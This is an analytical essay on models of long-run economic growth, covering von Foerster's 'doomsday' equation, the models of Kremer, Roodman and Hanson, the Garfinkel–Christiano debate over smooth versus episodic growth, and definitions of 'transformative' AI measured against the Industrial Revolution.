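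China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) had printing, large markets and an iron industry that used coal. Its history shows that invention and trade did not guarantee lasting growth. But the Jurchen and then the Mongols invaded, so it is unclear whether growth would have ended in peacetime.

| Comparison | What it counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| English productivity before and after 1600 | The settlement of 1688, the Royal Society or steam power as the start of growth | Whether they kept growth going |
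| English counties | Literacy, banks or nearby coal as the reason textile mills grew where they did | The effect of anything the counties shared, such as Parliament |
| European countries before and after 1500 | Permanent national traits as the whole explanation | Which of the changes after 1500 mattered |
| The Dutch Republic | Secure property and merchant government as sufficient causes | Whether growth needed them |
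| Song China | Markets and inventions as sufficient causes | What would have happened without invasion |

A country that met a condition but did not grow can show that the condition was not sufficient, but not that it was unnecessary. The Nobel citation credits Mokyr with identifying the "prerequisites" for sustained growth, and a prerequisite can be present for centuries without growth following. To show that a condition was unnecessary, researchers need a country that grew without it. Germany and Japan, for example, industrialised in the nineteenth century without a parliament as powerful as Britain's. But they could import British machines and methods, so their success does not show what the first country to industrialise needed.

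## Fitting one accelerating curve to population and world output

Some researchers think the human economy has always grown faster as it got bigger, so one curve describes its growth from farming through steam power. They doubt the assumption, shared by every explanation so far, that something unusual happened to growth. On this view, the takeoff in world growth needs no special cause, though historians could still ask why Britain came first.

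### An equation that reaches infinity

Let *y* be the size of the human population or of world output. The claim is that

growth rate of *y* = *s* × *y*^*B*

where *s* is a constant and *B* measures how strongly growth responds to size. If *B* is 0, growth is a constant percentage. If *B* is 1, a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. The solution follows in a few steps.

1. The growth rate is the yearly change in *y* divided by *y*, so d*y*/d*t* = *s* *y*^(1+*B*).
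2. The quantity *y*^(−*B*) shrinks as *y* grows. Its yearly change works out at −*sB*, the same amount every year.
3. A positive number that falls by the same amount every year reaches zero on a definite date, *t*ₑ. On that date *y* is infinite.
4. Before then, *y* = [*sB*(*t*ₑ − *t*)]^(−1/*B*), and the growth rate is 1/[*B*(*t*ₑ − *t*)].

With *B* = 1, a curve currently growing at 1 percent a year reaches infinity in 100 years, and one growing at 2 percent reaches it in 50. A smaller positive *B* delays this but does not prevent it. With *B* = 0.1, a curve currently growing at 1 percent reaches infinity in 1,000 years.

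Doubling times show why the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Each doubling takes 2^(−*B*) times as long as the one before, or 0.683 times as long if *B* is 0.55. World output doubled in the 19 years from 2000 to 2019. By this rule, the next doubling takes 13 years, the one after that 9, and the next 6. The infinitely many doublings after 2019 take a total of 19 × 0.683/(1 − 0.683), or about 41 years, so output becomes infinite around 2060. If every doubling took 19 years instead, output in 2060 would be about four and a half times its 2019 level.

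### Friday, 13 November 2026

The most famous fit of this kind came from an electrical engineering department. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that animals in a crowded environment compete with each other, whereas people can communicate and join forces against nature, so a larger population might improve everyone's chances. Their best fit was

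population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.990

The exponent is 1/*B*, so *B* is just above 1. The formula typically differed from the estimates by 7 percent. The number of years remaining in the formula reaches zero at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, give or take 5.5 years. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

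The supposed doomsday has now passed. World population was 8.062 billion in 2023, according to the World Bank figures in Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), while the formula gives 54 billion for the middle of that year. Population has been growing by a little under 1 percent a year, which puts it at about 8.3 billion on the supposed doomsday.

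It is debatable how seriously the three engineers meant their forecast, but they were apparently serious about the growth trend and joking about population becoming infinite. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, considers the paper tongue-in-cheek and points out that it ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control on births that would hold population steady. But von Foerster and his colleagues also wrote that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations, so people would be squeezed to death rather than starve.

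They also calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These predictions are hypothetical, because no ruler had usable figures for the whole world, and modern scholars supplied the early estimates. The curve also fails when extended backwards, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

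### Why more people might mean faster growth

Kremer gave the equation an economic basis by combining two assumptions.

1. Once one person has had an idea, everyone can use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, and technology improves at twice the rate.
2. A Malthusian economy turns better technology into more people, not higher incomes.
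3. Population therefore grows in proportion to the rate of technical progress, which is itself proportional to population. That is the equation above with *B* = 1.

His population series broadly agrees. Growth was below 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, 0.037 percent from then to the year 1, 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600, and about 2 percent in the 1960s. When he estimated *B* from data up to 1960, he got 1.22 with a standard error of 0.112. Adding the next two decades lowered the estimate to 1.03, and weighting all periods equally, regardless of length, produced values from 0.91 to 1.43. He warned that the data could barely distinguish between such values. The differences matter a good deal for a forecast, because at 2 percent growth the curve reaches infinity in 41 years if *B* is 1.22 and in 55 years if it is 0.91.

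Kremer also looked for a break at 1800. He found none in the full series, but he could find one if he ended the series in 1960, before population growth levelled off. He thought it plausible that research had become more productive around the Industrial Revolution. The foremost economic model of continuous acceleration is therefore compatible with a break.

Kremer's other test compares isolated regions instead of relying on the shape of a curve. At the end of the last Ice Age, around 10,000 BCE, melting ice sheets raised sea levels and cut several inhabited regions off from one another. If all the regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more potential inventors and should have advanced faster. The table gives his figures for about 1500, when Europeans were starting to reconnect these regions.

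| Region | People per km² | Population | Land (thousand km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 4.85 | 407 million | 84,000 |
| Americas | 0.36 | 14 million | 38,400 |
| Australia | 0.026 | 200,000 | 7,700 |
| Tasmania | 0.018 to 0.074 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 68 |
| Flinders Island | none | none | under 7 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australia had hunters and gatherers with boomerangs and polished stone tools. Tasmanians had neither of these tools and had lost the bone tools their ancestors made. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer notes that if technology were unrelated to size, the chance of all five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

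This regional comparison is the best evidence for the link between people and ideas, because even a 50 percent error in the population figures would not change the broad ranking. But there are only five regions, and they differed in more than size. Eurasia had far more plants and animals suitable for domestication than Australia, which could explain much of the gap between them. The density estimates for Tasmania also overlap with Australia's. When Kremer set his model to match the Old World's density, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the density in his table.

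### Putting chance inside the growth process

Kremer's statistical method adds each period's error after growth has taken place, which poorly describes a process whose growth rate depends on its size. Suppose *B* is 1 and a plague halves a population growing at 1 percent a year. Its growth rate also halves, and the date at which the model predicts an infinite population moves from 100 years away to 200. A lucky invention has the opposite effect. Early shocks keep altering the path for centuries, so the range of possible outcomes after a thousand years is much wider than a simple error term allows, especially at the upper end.

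Roodman therefore built random shocks into the equation. At every instant, output grows according to its size, loses or gains a fixed percentage (to allow for depreciation), and receives a small random shock. The equation gives a probability for every possible level of output after any interval, whether ten years or a thousand, so it can be fitted to historical estimates that are a few millennia apart at the start of the series and a few years apart at the end. Roodman chose the parameters that made these estimates most probable.

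To check the method, he simulated thousands of histories in which the true *B* was 0.552 and estimated *B* from each. His estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's method. His method was bound to do well on data from his own model, but the test shows how imprecise Kremer's can be.

Roodman's preferred fit uses 35 estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. It gives a *B* of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and a median date for infinite output of 2047. In the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. Starting the data a million years ago, or using yearly figures after 1950, moves the median date to between 2041 and 2073.

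Several features of the fit count against the projection, despite its apparent precision. The estimated parameters imply growth of about 7 percent a year for an economy as large as the world's in 2019, when actual growth was about 3 percent. The model's random shocks also get larger with output, which implies that annual growth in 2019 should have had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, far more than the world economy has shown since the Second World War. The projected date of infinite output has also moved later as data were added. When Roodman stopped the series in 2000, the median date was 2031, and another 19 years of data moved it to 2047. With DeLong's (1998) output series, also stopped in 2000, the median was 2022, which has already passed.

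Roodman reports that output rose faster than the model predicts in the first century of industrialisation, and that since 1960 it has fallen further and further behind the predictions. The fit is much worse for income per person, the quantity whose history is in dispute. For that series, the estimate of *B* is 1.7, and if the model starts from the income of 10,000 BCE, the typical simulated history reaches infinity before 6600 BCE. An equation with one variable cannot represent population growth absorbing the gains from technology, so it cannot produce incomes that stay flat for millennia and then rise.

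He does not believe that output will become infinite. He takes the infinity as a sign that the equation omits something that matters when growth is very fast, and he suggests three candidates. First, the equation assumes that every gain feeds back into further growth at once, which may be close enough at 1 percent a year but hardly at 1 percent an hour. Second, people would change how much they consume and invest if their circumstances changed radically. Third, the energy reaching the economy from the sun and the earth's interior is limited. In one of his simulations, production depletes natural resources, and an economy that would otherwise explode collapses to nothing.

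He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. He thinks growth could rise sharply again, most plausibly through artificial intelligence, or go into reverse. That is a reasonable warning against assuming that 2 or 3 percent growth will last forever, but the fit gives very little support to any particular date for such a change.

### What changed in the 1960s

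The feedback in these models runs from output to people, from people to ideas, and from ideas back to output. Around the 1960s, the first link stopped holding. The average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in 1950–55 to 2.47 in 2015–20, although people could afford to feed more children than ever. Von Foerster and his colleagues had wanted to reduce family size to just above two children, and much of the fall in births per woman happened without any worldwide control on births.

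The population's growth rate departed from the formula well before its size did. The table compares the 1960 formula with Roodman's population figures. Growth is the yearly average over the following decade (to 2019 in the last row).

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth in formula (%) | Actual growth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
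| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 8.7 | 1.2 |

In the 1980s, population was already growing more slowly than the formula required but was still above the curve. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found it ahead of schedule as late as 1994, halfway between the formula's publication and the predicted date. Someone checking only total population would have thought the formula was working well three decades after the acceleration had ended.

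Kremer's full model accounts for both the long stagnation of incomes and the later slowdown in population growth, which the single equation cannot do. In the model, population can grow only so fast, even in good times. Technical progress speeds up as population rises and eventually outpaces that limit, at which point income per person starts to climb. Richer parents then have fewer children, and population growth falls. If old ideas give only limited help in finding new ones, technology eventually grows at a steady rate that depends on population growth. However, Kremer was writing in 1993, when the fall in fertility was well known, so matching the slowdown does not test the model's ability to predict.

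Yakovenko, a physicist, has analysed the end of the acceleration with a simple chart. If *B* is 1, population is a constant divided by the years left, so one divided by population falls in a straight line to zero. In his data the line is nearly straight from about 1800 and points to zero in 2030. After 2000 the figures bend away from it. To describe the bend, he replaces the years left with

√((2030 − *t*)² + 32²)

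This expression never reaches zero, so population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of becoming infinite. Population then falls to 5.82 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects a peak in the mid-2080s.

The forecast is unconvincing, although the chart is convincing about the past. The formula is symmetrical, so population has to fall after 2030 exactly as fast as it rose before. It ignores births, deaths and the ages of people now alive. It implies that a population still growing by nearly 1 percent a year will start shrinking in four years, and will then decline by an average of about 1.1 percent a year for three decades. At current growth, world population has probably already passed the predicted maximum.

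A second group of physicists reached a similar view of the past from growth rates. On a hyperbola, one divided by the growth rate also falls in a straight line. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, found that it fell this way for about 290 years, on a line that would have reached zero in 2026. The trend then reversed and has stayed reversed for six decades. Their date for the turn is earlier than Yakovenko's because a change shows up in growth rates sooner than in totals.

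### What a good fit can prove

Both physics papers find that the hyperbola describes only the industrial era. Yakovenko fits slow exponential growth until about 3000 BCE, a gentle acceleration until about 1700, and a much steeper curve afterwards. He estimates that the speed of population growth quadrupled around 1693, and he attributes the change to industry and fossil fuels. Roodman's single curve for output therefore has no break over much the same history in which Yakovenko's two curves for population have a large one.

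A change in the assumed date of infinity can be offset by a change in the exponent. Yakovenko describes an earlier study in which Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as the date and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. All three curves fitted the data up to 2000 reasonably well. A straight line on a chart plotted against years before infinity is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the researcher chooses the date of infinity.

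The larger problem is the early data. Kremer recognised that the people who compiled them might have had a theory in mind. He argued that any such theory would have hurt his case, because McEvedy and Jones pictured population jumping after a major invention and then levelling off. He added that filling any gaps with exponential curves would also have made a steadily rising growth rate harder to find. This is a fair defence against the charge that his model was built into the data. But such smoothing would also remove the jumps and plateaus that a test for separate breaks needs to find.

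The output series add little independent evidence, because they use the same early population figures. Roodman also assumed that income per person between Maddison's few early estimates rose and fell with population. In his series, income per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although the survivors of the Black Death in England became much richer. Changing all the early output figures in the same direction, by up to their estimated margins of error, left his *B* between 0.49 and 0.62. That test covers errors in the level of early output, but not the possibility that the compilers smoothed out its fluctuations.

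Even so, some of the acceleration is certain. Kremer gives a population growth rate of 0.037 percent a year for the first ten thousand years after the Ice Age. At that rate, a single couple could have grown to the four million people alive in 10,000 BCE in only 39,000 years. Humans are much older than that, so growth must have been slower before farming. Growth since 1700 has also been many times faster than any plausible average for earlier millennia.

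The evidence that growth sped up steadily between the accelerations around farming and industry is very weak. Kremer's figures show growth doubling after the year 1, from 0.037 to 0.073 percent a year, but this depends on a population of 170 million in that year. If the population was above about 280 million, growth was slower in the sixteen centuries after the year 1 than in the ten thousand years before it. An error of that size is within the 75 percent margin that HYDE's compilers give for the period. Both sides accept the accelerations around farming and industry, which are large enough to show up despite such errors. A steady rise in the growth rate between them would favour a single curve over two separate breaks, but the population figures are too uncertain to show whether it happened.

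## History as a sequence of growth modes

The growth rate may have stayed roughly constant for thousands of years between farming and industry, rather than rising steadily, until a faster kind of growth took over. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) models history as a few growth modes, each a long period in which one process gives the economy a roughly constant growth rate. According to Roodman's article *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Coefficient Giving), Hanson was the first to study output rather than population over such a long span.

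### Adding exponentials together

In the simplest version, world output is the sum of processes that each grow at a constant rate, and total growth accelerates as a faster process comes to make up more of the output. Suppose an old process produces 1,000 units a year and doubles every 900 years, while a new one produces 1 unit and doubles every 15 years. Total output at first grows by 0.08 percent a year. After a century, the new process is about a tenth as large as the old one, and total growth is 0.5 percent. After two centuries, the new process is nine times as large, and total growth is 4.3 percent.

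A sum allows only one kind of transition. To let transitions be sharper or more gradual, Hanson combines the old process *x* and the new process *y* in a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function:

output = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

When *a* = 1, this is the ordinary sum. For any positive *a*, the growth rate of output is a weighted average of the two processes' growth rates, with a weight of *y*^*a* / (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*) on the new process.

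- If *a* = 2, the new process has a weight of 1 percent when it is a tenth the size of the old one, and 99 percent when it is ten times the size. It needs to grow only about a hundredfold relative to the old process to take over. If it doubles every 15 years, that takes about a century.
- If *a* = ½, the new process already has a weight of 24 percent when it is a tenth the size of the old one, but only 76 percent when it is ten times the size. Going from 1 to 99 percent takes relative growth of nearly 100 million-fold, or about 400 years.

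Hanson interprets a high *a* as competition between the processes and a low *a* as cooperation. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming should have replaced hunting quickly. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better tools for farmers.

### The fitted modes

The data are 54 estimates of world output over two million years, most of them from De Long's preferred series. For the time before 10,000 BCE, Hanson replaced De Long's figures with two newer population estimates. The table gives the results from the version he posted in May 2000. The last column compares output at the end of each mode with what the earlier modes alone would have produced.

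| Model and mode | Doubling time (years) | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | Growth it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum: hunting | 230,000 | 2 million BCE | | 420-fold |
| Sum: farming | 860 | 4700 BCE | 270-fold | 180-fold |
| Sum: unnamed | 58 | 1730 | 15-fold | 9-fold |
| Sum: industry | 15 | 1903 | 4-fold | over 80-fold |
| CES: hunting | 224,000 | 2 million BCE | | 480-fold |
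| CES: farming | 909 | 4856 BCE | 250-fold | 190-fold |
| CES: industry | 6.3 | 2020 | 140-fold | over 590-fold |

Hanson's sum of exponentials fits De Long's series with an average error of 1.8 percent and the CES version with 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. These are probably errors in the logarithm of output, because the series is too jagged for any smooth curve to follow within 2 percent. The better fit is weaker evidence for growth modes than it appears, because each of Hanson's models has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three.

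The mode with a 58-year doubling time has no obvious historical meaning. Hanson suspects it appears only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt. A sum of three modes fits visibly worse. The CES version removes the extra mode by making the transition very gradual. Its estimate of *a* is 2.4 for farming but only 0.094 for industry. At those values, farming's weight rises from 10 to 90 percent in about 2,400 years, fewer than three of its own doublings. Industry's weight takes about 430 years to do the same, from roughly 1805 to 2235, or 68 doublings, which is slow enough to be hard to distinguish from continuous acceleration.

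Hanson's October 2000 revision describes the modes in much the same terms. Each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than its predecessor. The two versions differ mainly in their forecasts.

In a comment on the 2020 post *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objects that Hanson's model, taken literally, has every later growth mode already present in tiny form from the start. In the four-mode fit, industrial output in the year 1 would have been about 1/10^38 of its 1903 level, far less than one person could produce. Hanson suggests a more plausible mechanism, in which a new mode cannot start until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. But his equations contain no such threshold, so fitting them to the data does not test this mechanism.

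He also looked for activities that were already growing at the industrial pace before the whole economy did. Scientific journals are a candidate. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. This is weak evidence that organised science drives the current mode, because some small activity is always growing quickly.

### Forecasting the next mode

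Hanson assumes that the amount of growth within a mode and the speed-up from one mode to the next both vary randomly around stable averages. Past modes then provide a sample for predicting the next one.

1. Count how many times the doubling time has halved at each transition. In the CES version, it halved 7.9 times from hunting to farming and 7.2 times from farming to industry.
2. Add an earlier transition. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, and going from that pace to the growth of hunting takes 7.3 halvings.
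3. Apply each speed-up to industry's 6.3 years. The next doubling time is 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.
4. To date the transition, assume that industry will last for as many doublings of output as an earlier mode did.

For the CES version, the fourth step gives 1976 or 1996, dates that had already passed, or 2072 if industry lasts for as many doublings as brain growth did. Counting the doublings of each process instead of those of total output moves the dates to 2067, 2075 and 2120. The four-mode sum gives 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, with a next doubling time of about three weeks to four years.

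The forecasts also changed between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (June 1998), Hanson expected a doubling time between one month and four years, possibly within 50 years. The doubling time is measured in weeks in the May 2000 abstract and in days in the October abstract. The October conclusion is more cautious about whether the change will happen. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes it as saying that the world economy "could see" a dramatic change within the next century, where the May version says "will likely see".

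The close agreement between 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks is misleading because the sample is so small. If the speed-ups are draws from a bell curve, a standard 95 percent prediction interval based on all three extends from about three and a half days to seven weeks. One of the three speed-ups uses brain size, which Hanson says is not directly comparable to economic output. Without that one, the interval extends from under two hours to seven years, which is no faster than the industrial mode.

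Even the speed-up from hunting to farming depends on very little data. The hunting mode starts with about 10,000 people two million years ago, an estimate from genetic evidence. Growing from there to 4 million people in 10,000 BCE takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years, which is the doubling time in the fitted sum. The hunting growth rate therefore depends almost entirely on two guesses about population. The genetic figure may also not measure the number of people alive. According to a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, geneticists estimate "effective" population size, which can be far below the actual population and can fall while the actual population rises.

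Hanson acknowledges in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor". He predicts that growth accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed about 5,000 years ago. That transition is much slower than the 2,400 years implied by his own fit, so the evidence he cites for a smooth change does not support the sharp one in the CES model.

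The industrial doubling time is easier to check. Hanson wrote in a later essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, that the world was still slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years. The CES version implies that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, and the four-mode sum implies about 2.4-fold, but output only doubled. De Long's series adds about 0.7 percentage points to yearly growth to allow for new goods, and the same adjustment raises the actual increase to about 2.3-fold. The four-mode sum was therefore close, while the CES version, which Hanson prefers, overestimated growth.

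The gap has since widened. By 2026 the CES version implies growth of nearly 6 percent a year, while the world economy has been growing at about 3 percent, or less than 4 percent with the allowance. If industry's true doubling time is 19 years, the speed-up from farming was about 48-fold rather than 140-fold. Another speed-up as large as one of the two past ones would then reduce the doubling time from 19 years to between four weeks and five months.

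Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the next century. The four-mode sum predicted 35-fold growth, close to the 37-fold growth in his data. The CES version predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the start of industry's dominance in 2060 instead of 2020. He concludes that the models predict growth rates better than dates. The sum's success is impressive, though he chose the form of both models after seeing twentieth-century growth.

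### Smooth or episodic growth

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) compares the growth-mode view with Kremer's theory that a larger population produces faster growth. He concludes that the early data are too poor to show a steady relation between the size of the economy and its growth rate. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all derive from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted the accelerating-growth equation to population data ending in 1700, the exponent *B* ranged from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, so the data are consistent with no acceleration before industrialization.

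Adding later data makes *B* significantly positive, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because a series with no growth before 1700 and steady 2 percent growth afterwards would also give a positive *B*. The test can detect that growth increased, but by itself it cannot show whether the increase was gradual.

Garfinkel also examined evidence that does not depend on the old population estimates. Archaeologists use radiocarbon to date charcoal, bones and other remains, and count how many come from each period. They correct for older material being more likely to have decayed, and treat a larger number as a sign of more people. Many of the regional graphs show a large burst of growth concentrated in a few thousand years, after which population levels off or falls. Archaeologists often attribute the burst to the start of intensive farming. Shennan, Downey and colleagues (2013), in *Regional population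 collapse followed initial agriculture booms in mid-Holocene Europe*, found such booms and busts after farming reached south-eastern Europe about 8,500 years ago. Their results contradict the usual assumption that population grew steadily once farming arrived.

These findings count against Hanson's account as well as Kremer's, since a burst followed by a collapse is not a long period of constant growth. Some radiocarbon research finds that early European farmers multiplied no faster than North American foragers of the same period. If growth was not hyperbolic, Garfinkel thinks each era was most likely a "hard-to-characterize mess" with a rough upper limit on the growth rate.

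In comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubts that radiocarbon can track population growth while people are changing how they live and what they make. Farmers who build permanent houses may leave more behind than hunters who move camp. Garfinkel puts the chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for choosing between the two views at about a third. *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record*, a conference talk, accepts such dates as a measure of population only "with several caveats".

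Christiano agrees that the population figures for the year 1 are probably too uncertain to show acceleration between then and 1500. But he argues that discarding bad data should return people to what they believed before seeing it, and that a single accelerating process should start out as more plausible because it has fewer adjustable numbers. Suppose two models start out equally plausible, one with one adjustable number and the other with three, and each number can take ten equally likely values. Each version of the simpler model then starts with a probability of 1 in 20, and each version of the other with 1 in 2,000. The best version of the three-number model must therefore make the data a hundred times more probable than the best version of the simpler one does for the two to end up equally probable.

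He also fitted spliced curves to simulated histories in which growth accelerated continuously but with random shocks. The fits looked good even though the simulations contained no breaks, which weakens the case for growth modes based on Hanson's small fitting errors.

Separate regional surges can also add up to smooth world growth. If ten regions of similar size each experience one sudden acceleration, at intervals of several centuries, world growth rises in many small steps. The radiocarbon bursts could therefore be real without showing that the world economy changed modes. Christiano makes a related point about causes. Garfinkel lists many differences between farming and industrial economies, including energy, transport, education and organised research. Unless something made them all change together, the presence of so many causes suggests gradual change.

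Garfinkel replies that these features did change within a few centuries, whatever the reason, and that economic historians generally describe industrialisation as a distinct transition. He adds that China had perhaps thirty times Britain's population and was similarly advanced, yet Britain produced far more than its share of the key inventions. This objection is weaker if ideas spread between countries, because luck may then partly explain which country industrialised first.

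Christiano relies mainly on the period after 1500, because the data are better and growth rose gradually, a pattern that three plain exponentials fit very badly. Garfinkel thinks even those data are too rough to show the exact shape of the curve. He notes that much of the population growth probably came from the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, a one-off event that could hide the underlying pattern. He also sees no reason why a transition lasting several centuries should look like the sum of two exponentials. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the episodic view harder to test, because almost any path from slow to fast growth would then fit it.

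Roodman argues that Garfinkel mostly tests whether *B* equals 1, when the important question is whether *B* is above zero, because growth accelerates with any positive *B*. Garfinkel's range of −0.2 to 0.5 rules out 1, but most of it is positive. Garfinkel accepted that *B* > 0 is the more important hypothesis and that his document had mixed it with *B* = 1.

Roodman's own results nevertheless give some support to a distinct industrial acceleration. When he fitted his model to output from 10,000 BCE to 1700, it gave roughly a one-in-ten chance of output as high as that of 1820 (a p-value of about 0.1). This is suggestive, but events with a one-in-ten chance happen often, and 1820 drew his attention partly because growth was already known to have risen by then. He concludes that growth accelerations "may be best seen as episodic", though he knows of no simple theory that generates such episodes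 from the state of the economy.

### Why jumps could continue

Episodic growth does not by itself make another acceleration less likely. On a chart of growth rates against output, Hanson's modes rise in steps and Kremer's equation rises smoothly, but their average slopes are similar. In the CES version of Hanson's model, output doubled 8.9 times under hunting before the growth rate doubled 7.9 times in the transition to farming. Output then doubled 7.6 times under farming before the growth rate doubled 7.2 times in the transition to industry. The ratios of growth-rate doublings to output doublings are 0.89 and 0.95, close to the *B* of 1 in Kremer's theory.

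Roodman points out that an endless series of modes in Hanson's model would take income to infinity in finite time. If each mode lasted eight doublings and grew 150 times faster than the one before, all the modes after an industrial one with a six-year doubling time would fit into about four months. Hanson does not expect an infinite series, and thinks growth would probably reach physical limits within a few decades of the next transition.

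Growth has not accelerated in the past sixty years, which is evidence against a smooth hyperbola but is what one would expect in the middle of a growth mode. Steady growth today therefore does not rule out another jump, just as steady growth under farming would not have ruled out the jump to industry.

Garfinkel is sceptical of hyperbolic growth but thinks that someone convinced of the episodic view, judging only by the two past jumps, should put the chance of at least one more above 50 percent. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a probability from a few trials, gives (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 75 percent, if hunting and farming are treated as two opportunities for a jump that each produced one. The calculation ignores any physical or economic limits on faster growth and does not estimate when another jump would happen. Roodman puts significant weight on the possibility that all the episodes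 are in the past.

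## Criteria for a transition of comparable size

Any estimate of the chance of another jump depends on which past events count as jumps. People often describe a change as "comparable to the Industrial Revolution" without agreeing on what should be comparable. Some mean that living conditions changed by a similar amount, some that growth sped up just as abruptly, and some that the world changed permanently.

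Much of the effort to define the phrase comes from research on AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "transformative" if it brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He chose those two events because he believes they caused "fundamental, permanent changes in the nature of civilization". Since this leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, under which AI would qualify in any of three ways:

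- It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform, at a similar cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages.
- It could form the core of some other technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

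Only the condition about jobs and wages can be checked without first deciding what counts as a comparable transition. The researcher Ajeya Cotra instead uses a numerical threshold, calling software transformative if it would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, assuming people used it wherever it was profitable. By Maddison's estimates, growth in income per person rose more than tenfold at 1820, from 0.05 to 0.54 percent a year. World output had been growing by 0.32 percent a year before then, and did not grow ten times as fast until after 1950.

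Permanence alone is a much weaker standard than comparable size. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of AI surveillance, which could irreversibly strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent and still fall far short of an industrial revolution.

### Six indicators of living conditions

*How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2017) is the most detailed attempt to measure the size of the change. Muehlhauser looked for indicators of human well-being and power that he could chart from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE, and chose six.

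| Indicator | Before industrialisation | Afterwards | Basis of the early line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 25 to 30 years | about 66 years in 2000 | A slow rise, drawn to fit scattered estimates |
| Income per person | $90 to $200 | $6,539 in 2000 | De Long's preferred series |
| Extreme poverty | nearly everyone | a continuous fall | A gentle slope, since the data start in 1820 |
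| Energy use per person | a very slow rise | a steep rise after 1800 | Estimates for leading regions |
| War-making capacity | under 0.2 points before 1600 | 250 points in 2000 | Judgements about leading regions |
| Share of people in democracies | 0.69 percent in 1800 | a steep rise | Zero for every year before 1800 |

Life expectancy varied by perhaps 5 years before industrialisation and then rose by about 36. For comparison, Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to American life expectancy. He concludes that no other transition in recorded history, good or bad, is remotely similar in size.

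The energy and war figures come from *The Measure of Civilization*, in which the historian Ian Morris scores societies over 15,000 years on energy use, organisation, information technology and war-making capacity. Energy here includes food, fuel and raw materials. In the Hoover Institution's charts of Morris's data (2023), energy use stays below 35,000 kilocalories per person per day up to 1500. By 2000, it was about 230,000 in the United States.

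Morris scored military power by comparing the size of armies, the range and force of their weapons, their speed and their supplies, and gave the strongest power in 2000 a score of 250. No army before 1600 scored even a thousandth of that. Muehlhauser uses the score as a sign of general technical ability, reasoning that a society able to bomb the other side of the world within hours can also carry people and goods there. That is reasonable, but the measure favours a late date for the break, because Morris finds an even larger leap between 1900 and 2000 than between 1800 and 1900, and nuclear weapons account for much of the destructive power.

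Morris scored only the leading regions of East and West, and the location of these regions changed over time. Muehlhauser expects world average energy use would rise less steeply, because people outside these regions probably used less energy.

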